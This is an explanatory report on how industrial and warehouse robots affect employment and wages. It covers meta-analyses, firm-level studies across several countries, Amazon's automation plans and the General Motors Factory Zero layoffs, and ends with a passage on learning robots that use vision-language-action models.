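*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025), the published version of their meta-analysis, pooled 644 estimates for employment and 195 for wages. Tier pooled 2,438 estimates for employment. Two larger collections cover wages. *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?* (Logchies, Coupé and Reed, 2024) is a successor to Tier's work from the same university, and *Robots and wages* (2025) is a separate meta-analysis.

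| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Studies | Estimates | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Employment | 32 | 2,438 | −0.03 |
| Guarascio and colleagues | Employment | 33 | 644 | −0.02 |
| Guarascio and colleagues | Wages | 19 | 195 | −0.03 |
| Logchies and colleagues | Wages | 52 | 2,586 | close to zero |
| *Robots and wages* | Wages | 55 | 2,468 | close to zero |

Neither employment meta-analysis found statistically significant publication bias in its main tests. When Guarascio and colleagues used methods that rely on the most precise estimates, their average employment estimate moved from −0.02 to between −0.004 and +0.007. They found a bias towards negative results for wages, and correcting for it left an effect of about −0.005. *Robots and wages* found little bias overall, but a preference for negative results in research on the United States.

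The choice of weights can change what the average describes. When Tier weighted estimates only by precision, 99 per cent of the weight went to one study with a huge sample, which measured how robots in the United States affect workers in Colombia. Tier rejected that average in favour of a method that assumes the true effect varies between settings. This method gave −0.027 when every estimate counted separately and −0.009 when studies with many estimates counted for less. Both are well below the 0.07 threshold in absolute size.

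### Losses that an average can hide

The individual estimates in Tier's collection average near zero but range from −0.93 to +0.74. Some of this spread is chance and some reflects real differences. Guarascio and colleagues calculate that an estimate for the United States is 0.07 to 0.09 lower than an otherwise similar one for the European Union, a gap several times the size of the overall average. They also find better results for non-routine jobs than for routine ones, and worse results for the wages of manufacturing workers and people with mid-level skills.

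Gains can also offset losses within a single country, as in Germany, where factories lost jobs but the count of all jobs shows no net loss. In Asia Times' *If the robots didn't take your job, AI probably won't either*, Coupé accepts that some workers may have lost out despite the wage results, and says that robots have made routine physical jobs less important.

A near-zero average could also mean that displacement and the productivity effect are both strong and cancel out, or that both are weak. *Do robots boost productivity?*, another meta-analysis, by the Frankfurt economist Florian Schneider (2025), supports the second possibility. He pooled more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and concluded that robots had so far raised productivity slightly at best. He also found a strong bias towards publishing positive results. If he is right, robots have created less new demand for labour than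 Graetz and Michaels's figure of 0.36 points a year implies, and where employment held up, exports, new tasks or job protection may explain more of it.

The common scale, partial correlation, measures how consistently employment moves with robots but leaves out how many jobs are lost per robot. Suppose two studies find the same loss per robot with the same margin of error, so that t is −4 in both. With about 700 degrees of freedom, typical of a comparison of American commuting zones, r is −0.15. With 900,000, as in a study that follows individual workers, r is −0.004. The first counts as a small effect and the second as no effect, although the loss per robot is the same. The average in a meta-analysis that mixes areas, firms and individuals can therefore be close to zero even when the typical loss is not.

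The number of estimates also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Three of the 32 studies in Tier's collection, on the United States, Mexico and Brazil, supply about 1,000 of the 2,438 estimates. Only one study is about China. About 85 per cent of the estimates use data from the International Federation of Robotics, and 24 of the studies use at least part of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

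Pooling many studies reduces random error but does not remove errors the studies share. In the federation's data, a robot from 1995 counts the same as one from 2015, and the number of robots is generally lower than in trade records. Most of the estimates also compare regions within a country, so they do not measure the national effect, as with the American local estimates.

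## What happens in firms that buy robots, and to their workers

The parts of the United States with the most robots lost jobs between 1990 and 2007 relative to other places. Yet firms that install robots usually end up with more workers than similar firms that don't. There is evidence for two possible explanations. The firms that buy robots might have grown anyway, and they may grow by taking customers from rivals, as in the earlier example of ten firms.

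### How much the buyers grow

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers, which reported every four years whether they used robots. Between 1998 and 2016, the number of workers rose by over 50 per cent in firms that had adopted robots between 1990 and 1998, and fell by over 20 per cent in firms that never adopted them.

Robots explain only part of that gap, because the firms that bought them were already larger, more productive and more likely to export. Koch and colleagues therefore compared each firm with its own past and with other firms in the same industry and year. They also used each firm's sales, productivity, exports and recent growth to estimate its chance of buying robots, and gave more weight to firms whose actual choice was less likely. For example, a non-buyer with an 80 per cent chance of buying counts five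 times, and one with a 20 per cent chance counts 1.25 times. This weighting makes buyers and non-buyers similar in the characteristics used for the estimate.

After these adjustments, buying robots raised employment by around 10 per cent and output by almost 25 per cent within four years. Some firms had bought their robots up to three years before reporting them in the survey, so the growth may have taken as long as seven years. Low-skilled employment also rose, and there was no reliable link between robots and mass dismissals.

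In France, robots were concentrated in a few large firms. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found that 598 of 55,390 manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015, and that these 598 accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. Over the five years, their total hours of work grew by 10.9 per cent relative to firms in the same industry and area with similar initial size and productivity. This comparison adjusts less for differences between the two groups than the Spanish one does. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that firms with better prospects than their size and productivity in 2010 reflected may have been more likely to buy robots, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of those prospects from the effect of the robots.

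American factories show a larger gain. *Robots and Work* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2025) matched plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 with others in the same industry and labour market. Employment at the plants with robots rose by 15 per cent relative to the others. Job advertisements rose by about 150 per cent, with more demand for design, maintenance and other technical skills.

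*Anatomy of Automation* (Baksy, Chandler and Lambert, 2025) followed 26,974 British manufacturing sites through a telephone survey. Between 2014 and 2023, 1,826 of them installed robots for the first time. The study compared these with sites in the same industry that had not yet installed any, and allowed for each site's recent growth. Employment was 5 per cent higher in the year of installation and about 8 per cent higher after four years. The four-year figure amounts to about 19 jobs at a site with 234 people, the average among sites with robots.

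Sites that install robots may be better managed than sites that never do, so Baksy and colleagues repeated the comparison against only sites that installed robots later. The gain was slightly smaller. As a further check, they assigned installation dates to sites at random fifty times and found an average effect of about zero.

These checks don't rule out a common cause. A parts supplier that wins a five-year contract may order robots and recruit staff for the same reason. Baksy and colleagues think sudden shocks are unlikely to explain their result, because firms plan robot purchases well in advance. But firms can plan recruitment in advance too, and most of the British increase came in the year of installation. Baksy and colleagues accept that they cannot interpret their result as strictly causal. They do cite French research on factory equipment in which a method closer to an experiment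 produced a larger estimated gain than their own method would have.

### What happens to their rivals

Acemoglu and colleagues also found that a French firm's employment fell by 2.5 per cent when the share of its market held by competitors with robots rose by 10 percentage points.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, and a firm with 200 of them and a fifth of the sales buys robots. On the French estimates, employment at that firm grows by 3.5 per cent, while its rivals lose 5 per cent of their jobs because a competitor with that share of the market now has robots.

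| | Workers before | Change | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that buys robots | 200 | +3.5% | 207 |
| Its rivals | 800 | −5.0% | 760 |
| Whole industry | 1,000 | −3.3% | 967 |

If a firm that buys robots adds 7 jobs and its rivals lose 40, the industry ends up with 33 fewer. Using the actual sizes of French firms, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that growth at the firms that bought robots raised industry employment by 0.7 per cent and losses at their rivals lowered it by 3.9 per cent, a net fall of 3.2 per cent.

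The buyer's gain in this example is 3.5 per cent, well below the 10.9 per cent reported earlier, mainly because these estimates give large firms more weight and large buyers grew less. The estimated effect on industry employment depends on this weighting. If every firm counts equally, buyers grow by 10.6 per cent and rivals shrink by about 1 per cent for every 10 percentage points of adoption. In the example, the buyer would then gain 21 jobs and its rivals would lose 17, so total employment in the industry would barely change.

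Weighting firms by size is the better way to estimate a total, but the result is imprecise. Allowing for the margin of error, rivals' loss is between about 0.4 and 4.6 per cent for every 10 points of adoption. An earlier draft by Acemoglu and colleagues put the fall in industry employment at 1.6 per cent, half the later figure. The sample covers only firms that were active throughout 2010–15, so it misses jobs that disappeared when a rival closed. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that higher productivity created in other industries.

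In the World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?*, Acemoglu describes the overall French effect as negative and comparable to the American one. The French research could therefore explain how firms that buy robots can grow while areas lose jobs, although it measures industries and the American research measured places.

Three other studies found losses at rivals. In Spain, Koch and colleagues estimate that firms without robots lose 10 per cent of their jobs when firms with robots make half of the industry's sales. That is about 2 per cent for every 10 percentage points of sales, close to the French figure. Firms without robots were also more likely to close. In the Netherlands, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen found in *Robots and Workers* (2025) that hours worked at rival firms fell by 6 per cent when their competitors' use of robots rose by one standard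 deviation, roughly the typical gap between industries. They predicted adoption in each Dutch industry from earlier adoption in South Korea and Taiwan, which makes a purely Dutch shock a less likely explanation for the losses. In the United States, Adrianto and colleagues found that losses at plants without robots roughly cancelled the gains at plants with them.

| Country and period | Employment at firms or sites with robots | Employment at rivals | Whole industry |
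|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1990–2016 | about +10% | −10% when robot firms have half of sales | not estimated |
| France, 2010–15 | +10.9% (hours) | −2.5% per 10 points of adoption | −3.2% |
| Netherlands, 2009–20 | +4.3% (hours) | −6% per standard deviation (hours) | not estimated |
| United States, 2010–22 | +15% | fell | about zero |
| United Kingdom, 2014–23 | about +8% | no fall found | mostly positive |

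(The gains at firms with robots are relative to firms without them, so losses at rivals can make them look larger.)

The British study, by Baksy and colleagues, is the exception. It found that employment at other sites in the same industry tended to rise after one site installed robots, though the increase was within the margin of error. The rise was clearer, at about 3 per cent, after a site installed or added computer-controlled machine tools, which cut and drill metal. An industry's total employment rose gradually in the four years after a large jump in its use of robots.

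Drives & Controls' *Researchers find automation boosts employment at UK manufacturers* (2026) reports some of the researchers' suggested reasons. Lower prices may enlarge the market, and automation may free people for programming, maintenance and customers' special orders. A general rise in demand could produce the same pattern, because it would lead some firms to buy robots and all of them to hire. Baksy and colleagues found no sign that the affected industries were already growing faster, but this does not rule out a boom that began in the year of installation. British buyers may also have taken customers from firms abroad, whose job losses the survey could not record.

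The British evidence on robots therefore suggests that rivals had no measurable losses, but it does not prove that they gained. Together, the five studies make it likely that firms with robots grow partly at the expense of other firms. Their results differ on whether those firms' losses are large enough to reduce an industry's total employment.

### Which workers lose inside the firm

A firm can grow while some of its workers become worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues studied Dutch firms by combining customs records of robot imports with tax records of pay and hours. Only 218 of the 46,914 firms in their data bought robots, but those firms employed 6.8 per cent of the workers.

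They separated "directly affected" workers, whose tasks robots can do, from everyone else. They defined the affected group in three ways: blue-collar workers with routine tasks, people in occupations such as welding and painting, and people with no more than secondary schooling. All three definitions gave similar results.

After a firm bought robots, hourly pay was about 5 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been for routine blue-collar workers and 3.5 per cent higher for their colleagues. But these differences partly reflect who worked at the firm. Firms that later bought robots already employed people with unusually high earning potential in jobs that robots could not do, and whose pay was growing faster. Following the same individuals over time gives much smaller effects.

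| Change after the employer buys robots | Routine blue-collar workers | Their colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | −0.8% | +1.5% |
| Hours worked in the year | −2.7% | −1.5% |
| Chance of being in work | −0.8 points | +0.3 points |

The 0.8 per cent fall in hourly pay could be due to chance, as could both changes in the likelihood of being in work. The gap between the two groups is more certain. Within the same firm and year, directly affected workers' pay fell by 2.3 to 3.4 per cent relative to their colleagues' pay, depending on the definition. Their likelihood of being in work fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to that of their colleagues.

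Personal income, which reflects pay, hours and employment, fell by about 1.5 per cent for directly affected workers and rose by about the same percentage for the others. A directly affected worker with an income of €40,000 would lose about €600 a year. Women and workers aged 55 or over did worse than others, and the least educated workers lost more than those with more education.

Existing workers put in fewer hours, but total hours at these firms rose by 4.3 per cent. The firm total includes new recruits, whom the study of individual workers leaves out. A rise in a firm's total hours therefore does not show that the people already working there when it bought robots got more work.

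Dutch law restricts dismissals, so similar workers in other countries might be more likely to lose their jobs. The study also provides little evidence on how long the losses last, because its main analysis of timing stops one year after the robots arrive. Most of the change in pay came in the year before they arrived, probably because firms were already reorganising. In German records covering twenty years, the significant losses were among people who had to change plant or industry.

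Robots at a rival firm can also harm workers. When competitors' use of robots rose by one standard deviation, directly affected workers at Dutch firms without robots lost about 4.6 per cent of their income relative to their colleagues. Those colleagues' hourly pay rose by about 3 per cent, presumably because firms with robots were competing to hire people like them. A welder whose employer never buys a robot may lose more than one whose employer does.

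### Whether production jobs shrink

Anders Humlum's research on Denmark, which Koch and colleagues summarise, uses official records to link robots to firms and workers. He found that firms with robots produced more but replaced production workers with engineers, researchers and skilled technicians. He concludes that robots caused a quarter of the fall in production workers' share of employment since 1990.

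The shift was weaker in other countries. At Spanish firms with robots, low-skilled employment grew about as fast as total employment. At French firms that bought robots, production workers' share of employment fell by 1.6 percentage points. Since total hours grew by 10.9 per cent, the average buyer probably still used more production labour than it would have without robots.

The British results suggest that timing may explain some of the difference. The share of production workers hardly changed after a site installed its first robots or its first computer-controlled machine tools. But when sites that already had computer-controlled machine tools added more, production workers' share fell by around 8 percentage points over six years. Baksy and colleagues think firms need experience with a machine before they can reorganise work around it. They didn't have a count of robots at each site,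 so they couldn't test whether the same happens when a firm buys more robots. If it does, studies that measure only the first few years after a purchase will underestimate the effect on production workers.

### Careers that stop rising

Robots can hurt workers who keep their jobs and pay, if the better jobs they would have moved into disappear. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, estimated this loss for the United States. They used 18 million CVs posted between 2000 and 2017 to calculate how often people moved from each occupation to every other. They combined these rates with local wages to estimate the "career value" of a job, the lifetime earnings that someone in it could expect, with later years counting for less.

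Between 2000 and 2016, higher wages added about $16,100 to the average career value, but fewer moves into better-paid occupations reduced it by $12,500. Production workers often moved into management or engineering in 2004, but did so noticeably less by 2016.

Petrova and colleagues then measured the effect of robots, using European robot adoption as a stand-in for American adoption, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the average career value in an area by about 1.5 per cent, or $3,360. Two-thirds of this came from lower wages and a third from worse prospects of moving up. The wage part, about 1 per cent, is close to the 0.77 per cent fall in local wages that Acemoglu and Restrepo found for an earlier period.

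People with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most. They had often built skills for a particular career, while younger workers could still change careers and older ones were harder to replace. Men lost more than women overall, although women in areas with many robots were more likely than men to drop out of management. A college degree gave little protection.

These figures are averages for everyone in an area, so they include many people who never worked near a robot. They are also forecasts of lifetime earnings, based on how people moved between jobs at the time. If moving into better jobs became easier again, the actual loss would be smaller.

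### Leaving work and claiming disability benefits

Some people who lose work to robots never return to work. According to Altindag and colleagues, Di Giacomo and Lerch (2026) found that some workers displaced in areas exposed to robots go on to receive disability benefits. Acemoglu and Restrepo had also found more disability claims in exposed areas between 1990 and 2007.

By contrast, Altindag and colleagues found that between 2004 and 2016, one more robot per thousand workers reduced total applications for federal disability insurance by about 8 a year for every 100,000 residents of working age. That implies about 35,000 fewer applications a year nationwide. The decline was largest among people aged 55 to 64, whose employment rose.

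Both findings can be right. Suppose robots put 10 people out of work in a population of 100,000, and all 10 apply for benefits. If lighter work lets 18 others with bad backs keep jobs they would otherwise have left to apply for benefits, applications still fall by 8. Research from the United States and Germany links robots to fewer injuries at work, which supports this explanation. But a Norwegian study found more sick leave in factories that adopted robots, and one American study found more overdose deaths in areas with more robots.

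Altindag and colleagues found that, over the period they studied, areas exposed to robots lost jobs at first and gained them later. Their result for disability applications holds after they account for the car industry's ups and downs, but it still comes mostly from places that make cars.

Older workers did worse than others at Dutch firms that bought robots, but in American areas exposed to robots, more people aged 55 to 64 were in work. The Dutch study follows people whose own employer bought robots, while the American one counts everyone in an area. Neither shows that older workers in general gain or lose.

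### Why firms buy robots

One reason firms buy robots is that labour has become more expensive. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for American manufacturing in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots*. They linked records of robot imports to census data on individual plants from 1992 to 2021. Their preferred method compares similar firms on either side of a state border, where the minimum wage differs but other local conditions should be much the same.

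They found that a 10 per cent higher minimum wage raises robot adoption by roughly 8 per cent. This is relative to the average adoption rate, so if 50 plants in every 1,000 would otherwise have adopted robots, 54 do. The effect is modest, but it is good evidence that the price of labour influences whether plants adopt robots.

The finding doesn't show how many jobs the extra robots eliminate, or whether the plants that buy them grow or shrink. Even if employment fell after a minimum wage increase, some of the drop could be because employers hired fewer people at the higher wage, without buying any robots.

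The growth figures for Spain and Britain don't show what happens in firms that buy robots because the minimum wage rose either, since they average over firms that bought robots for different reasons. Suppose a robot can do an hour of a person's work for $18. A firm paying a minimum wage of $17 keeps its workers. If the minimum wage rises by 10 per cent to $18.70, the firm buys the robot, but each hour of work still costs it a dollar more than before. It has no saving to pass on to customers, so it has less reason to expand than a firm that buys robots to meet a large new order.

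## Warehouses and a car plant, 2012–2026: jobs not created and layoffs blamed on robots

Between 2018 and 2025 Amazon more than tripled its US workforce, to almost 1.2 million, while filling its warehouses with robots. At Factory Zero, a General Motors plant in Detroit, more than 1,000 people lost their jobs in January 2026, and by June about 50 new robots were at work there. To tell whether robots created jobs at Amazon or destroyed them at General Motors, we would need an estimate of how many people each company would have employed without the robots.

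### A million robots and a growing workforce

Amazon entered robotics in 2012 by buying Kiva for $775 million. Kiva's machines look like large hockey pucks and carry towers of goods to workers who previously walked miles to collect them. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, puts the fleet at well over a million and perhaps 1.5 million, which is roughly the number of people in Amazon's operations worldwide. Even a million would equal a fifth of the industrial robots in the world's factories, though that count excludes wheeled robots like Kiva's. People still work among the machines. Stroh (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse*, describes staffed workstations at a site that can handle more than a million items a day.

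Amazon added both robots and workers, but the robots did not necessarily create the jobs. Online shopping surged during the pandemic, and Amazon would have needed many more people with or without robots. Robots may have brought in some of the extra orders by making handling cheaper and faster. Other orders were probably taken from shops, and the jobs lost there do not appear in Amazon's headcount.

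### The plan to avoid hiring

Outsiders can rarely find out how many people a firm would have hired without robots, but Amazon's planners estimated this in internal documents that The New York Times obtained in October 2025. According to *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, which reprints most of the newspaper's report, the automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. In 2024, executives told the board that they hoped to keep the US workforce from growing in the coming years, although they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. That would avoid more than 600,000 hires.

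| | Products sold (2025 = 100) | US workers | Products per worker (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 1.2 million | 100 |
| 2033 without the new robots | 200 | 1.8 million | 133 |
| 2033 with the new robots | 200 | 1.2 million | 200 |

If sales double and the workforce stays the same, output per worker doubles. With 600,000 more workers, it would rise by only a third. The planners therefore seem to have expected some increase in output per worker even without the new robots, perhaps because a company doesn't need twice as many office staff to sell twice as many products.

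This can happen without anyone losing a job. Amazon can replace people as they leave and never create the other 600,000 jobs. Those jobs would not appear in any count of layoffs.

Avoided hiring hurts people who are looking for work. The Times interviewed a 28-year-old man who lived near an Amazon warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia. He had passed the first screening for a job but could not get a slot for the final appointment, and he had not seen an opening there for five months. He did not know that Amazon planned to shrink the warehouse's workforce. But nobody can prove that he would have got a job without the robots, and the same is true of almost anyone affected by avoided hiring.

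Lower prices would probably restore only a small part of the lost work. The planners expected to save about 30 cents on each item by 2027. If Amazon took all of that off the price of a $20 item, the price would fall by 1.5 per cent. Even with an elasticity of demand of 4, sales would rise by only 6 per cent. Most of the planned doubling in sales would have to come from something else, such as faster delivery or the growth of online shopping.

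### Shreveport and Stone Mountain

Amazon opened its most advanced warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2024. The warehouse has a thousand robots, and people barely touch an item once it is packaged. Amazon calculated that the warehouse employed a quarter fewer people in its first year than it would have without automation, and expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. The company plans to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027.

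Shreveport has about 2,000 employees. If that is three-quarters of the number it would have needed without the robots, they have already removed the need for almost 700 people. More than 160 of the employees are robotics technicians, who earn at least $24.45 an hour, compared with starting pay of $19.50 for ordinary hourly workers. Amazon's comparison presumably covers everyone in the building, so the reduction of almost 700 would already take these better-paid jobs into account.

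Amazon is refitting its Stone Mountain warehouse, which has about 4,000 workers, with robots. An internal analysis projected that the warehouse would then process 10 per cent more items with up to 1,200 fewer employees. Without the robots, the extra items would require about 400 more workers if staff numbers rose in line with output. The projected loss is therefore up to 1,200 jobs, or up to about 1,600 counting those that would otherwise have been added.

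| Measure | Jobs lost at Stone Mountain |
|---|---|
| Layoffs | 0 |
| Fall in the number of employees | up to 1,200 |
| Shortfall compared with the same output without the new robots | up to 1,600 |

The plan also relies more on temporary staff, so the loss of permanent jobs could be larger. Amazon told the Times that the final headcount could change and that some warehouses would have more employees after a refit.

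### What Amazon says

Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group within the company. It said it was about to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season, but would not say how many of those jobs were permanent. Udit Madan, who runs its worldwide operations, argued that savings in one part of the business pay for jobs in another, such as new delivery depots in rural areas. Tye Brady, Amazon's chief roboticist, had said earlier in the year that the robots would replace tasks and not workers (Nusca, 2025, *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*).

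Fortune (2025) describes a bolder argument, that a highly automated warehouse could still employ a thousand people or more. More robots would process more orders, leaving people more errors to sort out and more machines to repair. Even if this were true of every automated warehouse, Amazon could still avoid hiring. If a warehouse with 1,000 workers doubles its orders without adding staff, Amazon does not need to open a second one with another 1,000.

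Acemoglu told the Times that if the plans worked, Amazon would become "a net job destroyer, not a net job creator". This goes further than the documents, in which Amazon's own workforce stops growing. He was more concerned that other firms would copy Amazon's methods if they proved profitable. A rival that automated without doubling its sales would need fewer workers than it has now.

### The plan so far

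The plan's first target date is 2027, so events up to late 2026 can test it only loosely. Koetsier's figure for Amazon's staff is approximate and worldwide, so it cannot show whether the US workforce has stopped growing. Amazon did announce large layoffs in the month of the Times report, but these affected about 14,000 office workers, according to *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* (Roytburg, 2025).

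By 25 February 2026 Amazon had stopped using one of the new machines, Blue Jay, which it had presented in October 2025. Blue Jay was a set of robotic arms that combined the work of three robotic stations, and Amazon intended it to become a core technology at its same-day delivery sites. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), an article on Amazon's website, reported that it could handle about 75 per cent of the types of item the company stores. Amazon said it would keep the underlying technology, but the decision is a setback for the plan to run same-day sites with very few people. It matters less for the 600,000 figure, which depends mainly on large warehouses like Shreveport.

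In October 2026 Amazon announced its largest Christmas hiring plan yet (Hale, 2026, *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*). This shows that the company still needs many people when orders peak, but it is weak evidence against the plan, because a firm can hire more temporary staff each December while its permanent workforce stays level. A better test would be the number of items Amazon handles per hour worked by its US warehouse staff, including temporary workers. If the plan is on course, that number should be rising much faster than before Shreveport opened.

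### Injuries in robotic warehouses

Robots also change the jobs that remain. Koetsier reports that Amazon's rate of recordable injuries and other incidents fell by 43 per cent in six years, and credits robots with part of the fall. But Amazon also made other changes in those years, so the fall alone does not show how much, if anything, robots contributed.

In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (ILR Review, 2025), Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones. Severe injuries were about 40 per cent lower in the robotic warehouses, but minor ones were about 77 per cent higher. If a conventional warehouse had 100 injuries of each kind, a robotic one would have about 60 severe and 177 minor, which is more in total. A plausible reason is that workers in robotic warehouses walk and lift less but repeat the same few movements more often.

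### Fifty robots and a thousand layoffs

In June 2026 news outlets around the world reported that General Motors had replaced more than 1,000 people at Factory Zero with 50 robots. NDTV's *General Motors Facing Backlash For Replacing Over 1,000 Human Workers* is typical. The machines are "cobots", robot arms that work beside people without a fence and stop if they bump into someone. They attach heavy body panels to vehicles moving down the line, according to Fierce Sensors' *GM's cobots enter the age-old factory automation debate*. James Cotton, who toured the plant as president of the local United Auto Workers union branch, estimated that there were 50 robots.

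| Date | Event at Factory Zero |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | General Motors announces a cut from two shifts to one |
| 20 November 2025 | It notifies the state of 1,140 permanent layoffs |
| 5 January 2026 | The layoffs take effect |
| 16 March to 13 April 2026 | It sends home about 1,300 more workers temporarily |
| June 2026 | The press reports the cobots |

In its notice to the state, General Motors blamed the layoffs on slow sales of electric vehicles, according to CBS News' *General Motors invoking 1,140 layoffs at Detroit's Factory Zero*. At the time, in January, union officials also linked the layoffs to changing demand for electric vehicles, as Burke (2026) reports in *GM cuts more than 1,100 jobs at Detroit-area EV plant*.

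By June the union was objecting to the cobots General Motors had brought in after the layoffs. In the Miami Herald's *Automakers and workers face existential fight over robots, future*, Cotton says that more than 1,000 members were still laid off and that the company should have recalled some of them instead. These were most likely the people who lost their jobs in January, since the later group was due back in April. Andrew Bergman, one of the laid-off workers, blamed the layoffs on the decision to build luxury electric vehicles. He also accused the company of using the layoffs to install machines that could "take away future work", which is a claim about avoided hiring. Other remarks by Cotton, such as that robots were "taking away jobs from people", were easier to turn into the headline.

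General Motors says the layoffs were due solely to poor sales and had nothing to do with the robots, according to Audacy. The company says it is installing cobots across its factories to improve safety and stay competitive.

### How far sales explain the layoffs

Sales of the vehicles made at Factory Zero fell after a federal tax credit of $7,500 expired. US sales of the plant's electric Silverado, Sierra, Hummer and Escalade totalled 19,965 in the first half of 2025 and 13,520 in the first half of 2026, a drop of 32 per cent (calculated from the sales by model in Rosenholtz, 2026, *GM Still Leads The US In Sales. But EV Demand Is Slipping*). General Motors also took charges of about $7.6 billion over two quarters as it cut back its plans for electric vehicles (Chapman, 2026, *GM hit with $6 billion in charges as EV incentives cut*).

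Cobots at Factory Zero cannot explain the job cuts made elsewhere at the same time. The October announcement also covered 550 people at a battery plant in Ohio, according to the Associated Press (2025). Three parts suppliers in the Detroit area gave notice of another 468 layoffs, which IBTimes UK's *GM's 'Factory of the Future' Cuts to Half Capacity* links to lower production of electric vehicles.

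The union branch lost about half its members while sales fell by only a third, but this gap is not good evidence that robots caused the additional job losses. A plant with two shifts cannot easily cut two-thirds of one, and some vehicles sold in early 2026 may have come from stock, so production may have fallen more than sales.

The numbers in the headline are also implausible. For 50 robots to replace 1,000 people, each would have to do the work of 20. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that an industrial robot does the work of three people, so 50 robots would do the work of 150. Even that may be too many here, because cobots generally work more slowly than ordinary industrial robots.

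In *No, 50 Robots Didn't Replace 1,000 General Motors Workers*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours automation, Long (2026) argues that weak demand explains the layoffs. Long adds that the cobots do one task, bolting on body panels, while the workers did many. This is a good reason to reject the figure of 1,000, but the cobots may still have replaced some workers, since an employer can share out the remaining tasks among fewer people. Long also argues that anyone the robots displaced would not be permanently unemployed. The American evidence is less reassuring, because about three-quarters of the additional people without jobs in areas exposed to robots had stopped looking for work.

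### Evidence that would separate the causes

The sequence of events supports the company's account but doesn't prove it. Firms plan robot purchases well in advance, and General Motors could have decided how many people to keep with the cobots in mind. The date it ordered the cobots would help to settle this. If it ordered them only after fixing the size of the layoffs, the cobots cannot have been a reason for the layoffs.

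Labour hours per vehicle would be more informative, provided the plant was building vehicles at the same speed before and after the cobots arrived. Displacement would lower that figure, whereas a fall in sales alone should not. Marick Masters, a professor at Wayne State University, says in the Miami Herald's *GM, UAW face sudden high-stakes factory rift* that hours per vehicle have fallen by 50 to 70 per cent since the 1980s.

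General Motors' plant in Flint, Michigan, could serve as a comparison. The company was preparing to build more heavy-duty pickup trucks there while Factory Zero stood idle (Ellichipuram, 2026, *General Motors extends idle period at Detroit EV plant*). If Flint also received cobots, weak demand could not explain a fall in its hours per truck.

The clearest test would come if sales recovered and Factory Zero needed its second shift again. If General Motors then hired 1,050 people to do the work that 1,140 did before, the cobots would have displaced 90 people, even though none of them lost their jobs to a robot in January 2026. That test looks distant for now. The company's total sales fell by 6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which dpa-AFX's *General Motors Q3 Sales Drop 6% To 670,974 Vehicles* (2026) attributes partly to a much smaller market for electric vehicles.

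### Ask for the comparison case

Anyone reading an announcement about robots and jobs should ask how many more people the same output would have required without the robots. That number is the displacement, even if nobody was laid off. They should also ask how much of the output exists only because of the robots, since the work it brings offsets displacement.

Hyundai's new electric-car factory in Georgia will eventually have more than 8,000 workers alongside more than 1,000 robots and automated vehicles. If an older design would have needed 10,000 people to build the same cars, the machines displace 2,000 workers. But if Hyundai would not have built an American factory without the machines, they bring Georgia 8,000 jobs, some perhaps at the expense of car workers elsewhere.

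## Robots that learn tasks, 2022–2026: what they can do and where they work

A welding arm repeats movements that an engineer has programmed, which works because clamps and conveyors bring every part to the same spot. Nearly all research on robots and jobs concerns such machines. Since 2022 engineers have been building robots that learn from examples and base their movements on what their cameras show. Such a robot can fold a towel that lies in a different heap each time, even though no programmer could describe every heap in advance.

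Robots that learn tasks are the reason for the forecast that more capable robots will displace workers. If a firm could move a robot from packing to sorting by giving it a new instruction, the firm could automate many small jobs that have never justified an engineer's time. By late 2026 the best of these robots were reliable at tasks they had practised, but they still failed often in unfamiliar surroundings, and few did commercial work.

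### From camera images to movements

Most newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary words into motor commands. Google's RT-1, from December 2022, was an early example. These models learn from recordings that pair images and instructions with the movements that followed.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the aim with a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils. It should also pick up blue ones, or pencils lying at another angle in different light, without new recordings. The hardest test is a complicated combination of scene, object and action that is not in the training data.

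The American company Physical Intelligence introduced one such system, π0.7, in April 2026. Suppose someone tells a robot running π0.7 to open an air fryer. The cameras photograph the kitchen, and a small network generates a picture of how the scene should look after the next step, with the fryer's drawer open. The main network uses the camera images, the instruction and the generated picture to produce the next short series of arm movements. The cameras then take new images and the cycle repeats. If someone pushes the fryer along the counter, the new images show its new position and the robot changes its movements, whereas a programmed arm would reach for the old position.

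Physical Intelligence also trains the network on failed and slow attempts. According to The Decoder, it labels these attempts so the network can learn from them without treating them as examples to copy.

Other companies train their robots on different kinds of data. Agility Robotics, an American company whose two-legged robot Digit carries boxes, combines remote-control demonstrations with tens of thousands of simulated scenarios run in parallel, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, uses a large dataset of human behaviour called Index.

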